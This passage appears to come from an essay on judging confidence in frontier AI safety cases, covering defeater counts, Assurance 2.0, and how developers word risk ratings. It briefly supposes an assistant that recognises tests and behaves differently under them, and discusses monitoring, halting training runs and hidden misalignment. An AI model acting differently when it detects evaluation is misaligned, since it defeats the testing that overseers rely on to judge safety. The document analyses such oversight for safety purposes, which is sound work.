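Goodenough and his colleagues would write this as 7|10, with a vertical bar so that nobody reads it as a fraction. It means that the engineers have eliminated seven of the ten defeaters they identified. It doesn't mean that the claim is 70% likely to be true, because the count ignores how likely the open defeaters are. For example, 7|10 could describe a case where the three open defeaters have independent chances of 1%, 2% and 5% of being correct, which makes the chance that none is correct about 92%. It could also describe a case where those chances are 10%, 20% and 30%, which makes it about 50%.

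The count also depends on how the company words its list. If it divides "many test tasks are copies" into exact copies and near copies, and eliminates both, it has 8|11. The eliminations are also uncertain. If the engineers have independent 95% confidence in each of the seven responses, the chance that all seven are sound is about 0.70, which matches seven tenths only by coincidence. Assessing how reliable the eliminations are therefore brings back the problem of combining many claims.

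Unlisted defeaters cause more trouble. Suppose a new reviewer thinks of five more that the company hasn't answered yet. The score becomes 7|15, although the assistant is the same and the company understands it better. A company that wanted a good score could avoid such reviewers, or it could add 90 trivial defeaters, eliminate them all and report 97|100. Even a score of 10|10 covers only the ten defeaters on the list. If reviewers think there is a 15% chance of a serious defeater that nobody has thought of, the probability that the claim is free of defeaters cannot exceed 0.85, however many listed ones the engineers eliminate.

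The cyber misuse case shows how hard it is to deal with unknown attacks. The developer can't list attacks that nobody has invented, so it relies on monitoring to catch them. But monitoring might fail, and judging how much that matters requires an estimate of the harm from those same unknown attacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests putting more emphasis on resilience, so that society could withstand a kind of attack nobody had foreseen.

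The paper leaves open whether eliminating a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. In probability terms, the answer depends on whether reviewers had already allowed for the defeater. Suppose they put the claim at 0.90, having allowed a 5% chance for a particular defeater that would make it false. Ruling that defeater out raises the claim to 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. If they had never thought of the defeater, learning of it should first lower their confidence, and eliminating it may only return their confidence to 0.90.

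A list of named defeaters is still more useful to a reviewer than either 7|10 or 0.92. It shows which doubts the company has investigated and how, and an outsider can add to it. In this respect it resembles a corroboration report, which describes particular attempts to refute a claim. Cohen was less strict than Popper, however. He regarded his grades as a guide to how far we may rely on a claim, and he let a claim keep a grade it had earned after it failed a harder test.

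### How Assurance 2.0 uses both

Assurance 2.0 combines the two approaches but uses them for different purposes. Bloomfield and Rushby assess a safety case in four ways: the logic of its argument, its probability, the defeaters people have raised, and the doubts that remain. Logic comes first, and reviewers must agree that the subclaims and side-claim of each step, if true, prove the claim above them, because a step that only makes its conclusion likely may hide a flaw.

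The aim is "indefeasible confidence", which reviewers have when they have considered and answered objections so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining doubt would change the decision. Popper would have accepted the search for objections but probably not this confidence about its result.

Under these rules, a claim counts as *unsupported* while any defeater against it remains unresolved, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top claim. The company's failure-rate claim would therefore get no partial credit for its 7|10. It wouldn't count as false, though, because a flaw in the argument doesn't prove that the assistant writes vulnerable code.

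The company can then refute each open defeater, change the assistant or the argument so that the defeater no longer applies, or accept it as a residual doubt. It may accept a doubt only if the combined risk from all doubts of the same kind is small enough. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten minor warnings that an automatic checker couldn't resolve might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

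The possibility that the assistant recognises tests seems serious, since it could undermine all 1,000 results at once. The company might narrow its claim to the test conditions, but the narrower claim would no longer support a release. It would do better to add safeguards that work whether or not the assistant recognises tests, such as a separate program that blocks dangerous code, and to base its claim on those.

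The probability calculations come only after the argument has passed these checks. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that the absolute values of these probabilities "carry little significance" and that the calculations serve to compare arguments, or parts of one argument. For example, engineers might use them to judge whether they can safely do less testing on a less critical component. If a company needs a definite probability of failure, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating it in the claim itself and supporting it with evidence, as the cyber misuse paper also suggests.

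This division of labour seems sensible, because a high probability can't make up for an unanswered objection. But it relies heavily on yes-or-no judgements. Reviewers must have some level of doubt at which they would refuse to call a subclaim "true", and twenty subclaims that barely pass may still make a weak argument. The probabilities are meant to reveal this weakness, so a safety case should report them even if nobody takes the exact values seriously.

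Assurance 2.0 also requires "near-complete understanding of how the given system works", which nobody has for a large trained network. A company following the method strictly might be able to complete a safety case only for the safeguards around its assistant.

### What AI developers write

AI developers rarely give a probability of safety in their public documents. In September 2026, OpenAI described safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" and called them an "aspirational north star". It expects them to be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* announced that the company had introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

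The phrase "arguments about risk" suggests the probability reading, since risk usually combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. But much of what OpenAI reports is test results and descriptions of safeguards. For instance, it says a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This figure is evidence under both readings. It doesn't show that OpenAI can stop any dangerous run in 35 seconds, because someone or something first has to notice the danger and give the order.

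OpenAI also describes its safeguards as "defense in depth", with separate protections at different stages. The phrase fairly describes the design on either reading, but a claim about how much the layers reduce risk needs evidence that they don't all fail for the same reason.

It is easier to support a claim that a model *has* a dangerous capability than a claim that it lacks one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that the company now believed its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, a suitably equipped model at this level can find unknown security holes and work out how to attack many well-defended systems through them, without human direction. This claim is categorical, and successful attacks can justify it much more directly than failed attacks can justify saying that a model cannot do these things. Wrongly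 announcing the capability would also be less dangerous than wrongly ruling it out, since the designation led OpenAI to require stronger safeguards, so a company can reasonably announce a dangerous capability on weaker evidence than it would need to announce that the capability is absent.

Pogorelec reports that in November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low". An earlier Anthropic risk report called it "very unlikely" that the company's models had severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about. Both are statements of probability without numbers. A strict follower of Popper could write that the company's assessments had found no such misalignment and explain how hard the company had looked, but could not write that such misalignment was unlikely.

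Anthropic changed its risk rating from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1 and attributed the change to greater uncertainty. The rating alone would not have shown the reason. In Keynes's terms, a rating can change because the evidence points to more danger or because there is less reason to trust the evidence, so readers need the explanation as well as the rating.

Words can also mean different things to different people. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, which failed partly because officials interpreted the assessment "fair chance" differently. Numbers can mislead too. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers were seriously worried about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that greatly understated the risk.

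A developer could reduce both dangers by giving a range next to the word and listing the main doubts behind it. If "low" means up to a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe for each model, ten independent releases with that rating could carry almost a 10% chance of at least one catastrophe. If it means up to 1 in 10,000, the chance is at most about 0.1%.
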